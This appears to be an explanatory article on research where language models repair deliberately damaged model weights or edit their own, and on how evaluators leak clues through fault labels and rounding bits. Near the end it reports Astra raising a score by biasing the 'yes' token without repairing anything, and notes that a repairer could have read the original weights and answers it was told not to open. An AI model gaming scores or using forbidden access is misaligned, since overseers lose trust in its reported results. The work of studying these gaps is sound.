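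### Behaviour, weights and preservation

Only Test B is useful for judging repairs to BERT, because the planted fault cut accuracy on Test B from 53.1% to 13.0% but barely affected Test A. Bolla and colleagues also measured the weight error, where 0 means an exact restoration. To check whether repairs preserved the original model's behavior, they calculated the KL divergence between the original and repaired models' predictions on 50 factual prompts.

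| BERT | Test B | Weight error | KL divergence on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Black-box search | 34.9% | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| Language model | 50.0% | 0.271 | 0.022 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | 1.014 | 1.829 |
| Language model, then LoRA | 80.2% | 0.334 | 1.437 |

An evaluator using only Test A would have ranked the black-box search slightly above the language model, but the language model ranks higher on Test B and both other measures.

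The model fine-tuned with LoRA scored 29 points higher than the undamaged model, which restoration alone cannot explain. It had learned the task while the planted damage remained in its weights, and its predictions about unrelated facts differed greatly from the undamaged model's.

On SmolLM2, LoRA raised perplexity on technical text from 66 to 184, while the language model's repair left it at 66. Applying LoRA after the repair gave a perplexity of 68 and a Test B score of 89.1%, compared with 76.6% for the original. Combining the two looks attractive for users who want the model to learn the task and keep its other abilities, but 50 factual prompts and 32 technical sentences are a small test of those abilities.

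### A language model that repairs its own copy

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* tests whether the language model Qwen3.5-27B can repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of a matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random numbers, typically 200 times as large as the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model carried out the repair, but it could read and run only the damaged copy, and the researchers told it only that some values had become corrupted.

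In each session, the model could run the copy up to 20 times, each time on a batch of practice problems, and run other code up to 200 times. The software blocked gradient training. It also rejected changes to the last stage of the network and edits that only rescaled a whole matrix, because these could act like a change of temperature. Claude's edits in Kundu's replication would have broken this rule. The model could test an edit by running the edited and unedited copies on the same problems with the same random seeds, which gives a paired comparison.

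The language model first edited the early layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in one matrix in layer 30 and at most 163 times the median in the others. The model capped all weights at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others from earlier layers. In its last test, 16 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

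The researchers then used 200 problems that no session had seen:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Copy after the whole repair | 33.0% |
| Copy after only the change to the matrix in layer 30 | 55.0% |

The 19 unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. The model's final test could not detect this drop because it compared the whole edit with a copy that got nothing right. Testing the parts of the edit separately would have revealed it.

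The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of questions about images from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. The session had used only written mathematics problems, so this is good evidence that the repair reduced the damage itself and did not just fit those problems. But the fault was easy to find, since a short script that ranked the same matrices by the same ratio would have put the damaged one first. The researchers had chosen such strong noise because weaker noise did not break the model.

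In a second experiment, the model edited its own undamaged weights to improve at mathematics. The software tested each finished edit once on problems reserved for that test, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. The repair of the damaged copy had no such check. In the first eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. On 490 new problems with eight answers to each, the best two edits raised accuracy from 57.2% by 6.6 and 4.0 percentage points.

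An earlier session without the reserved problems produced an edit that gained 7.3 points in the session's own tests but only 1.1 on the new problems. The token limit may explain part of this difference, because the edit mainly helped the model finish its answers within the limit, which was 4,096 tokens during the session and 16,384 in the final test.

The researchers stress that accuracy rose from each submitted edit to the next. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three independent edits with different accuracies would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

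The option to withdraw helps only when the model judges its edit correctly. In the experiment without reserved problems, a version with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Software that automatically rejects edits that score poorly on reserved problems would be safer.

### Clues to a planted fault

Evaluators plant faults so that they know the right answer, but the repairer can learn some of it too. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, the command that started a session returned the name of the fault type, which could reveal how many columns were damaged. Their label for the compound fault lists its three parts. A language model that saw such a label would know what to look for.

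The original weights and the test answers were also in the same program as the damaged model. The language model was instructed not to look at them, but there is no record of anything that would have stopped it. It could also request the final test score and then propose another edit. Bolla and colleagues found no evidence that it did so.

Kundu found a similar gap while preparing an experiment. Claude's Python session could read a folder that contained the unmodified version of one of the models under test. Kundu blocked access to the folder, and an audit of earlier sessions showed that Claude's code had not opened any files.

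Rounding can leave a less obvious clue to which weights were altered. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) planted faults in SmolVLM and LFM2-VL, two models that answer questions about images. Their weights had 16-bit precision, but the files stored them as 32-bit numbers, so the last 16 bits of every weight were zero. Multiplying a weight by some factor in 32-bit arithmetic usually makes some of those bits nonzero, which shows that the weight was changed.

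The main fault rescaled a quarter of the rows in one matrix, added noise to part of the network that processes images, and reversed the signs of some other weights. Astra received no description of the fault, but it detected the filled bits and used them to find most of the damaged weights. It also used them to work out the scale factors, much as a customer could look for the percentage that turns the odd prices back into whole euros.

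Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights to 16 bits. The damage remained, and the rounded and unrounded copies gave the same answer to every test question, but most of the benefit of the repairs disappeared:

| Model | Accuracy before damage | Points gained, unrounded | Points gained, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 83.3% | 45.3 | 0.3 |
| LFM2-VL | 75.0% | 17.1 | 3.6 |

To confirm the cause, Aluguvelly put tiny marks in the last bits of the rounded weights. Astra's edits raised SmolVLM's accuracy from 46.9% to 72.9% when the marks were on the damaged weights, but accuracy fell to 45.8% when they were on decoys. A fixed script that used the rounding trace recovered most of Astra's gain on the unrounded SmolVLM and slightly exceeded Astra's gain on LFM2-VL. Aluguvelly therefore recommends that studies of weight repair state the number format of the weights and include a rounded copy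 as a control.

Rounding does not remove every clue. The rescaled rows in LFM2-VL still had unusual sizes, and four of six sessions found them, though none found the noise. On the rounded SmolVLM, a prompt sentence naming a useful statistic raised accuracy by 19.0 points more than a placebo sentence did. Aluguvelly wrote that sentence knowing what the fault was, so the result does not show that Astra could have found the fault alone.

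In one session, Astra raised the model's score without repairing any damage. The damaged LFM2-VL answered "no" to 94 of 96 questions, although the right answer was "yes" for half of them. Astra multiplied the numbers that represent the word "yes" by 1.15. The model then answered "yes" 62 times and got eight more questions right. Comparing the edit with the original weights revealed this shortcut, and scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately would have revealed it too.
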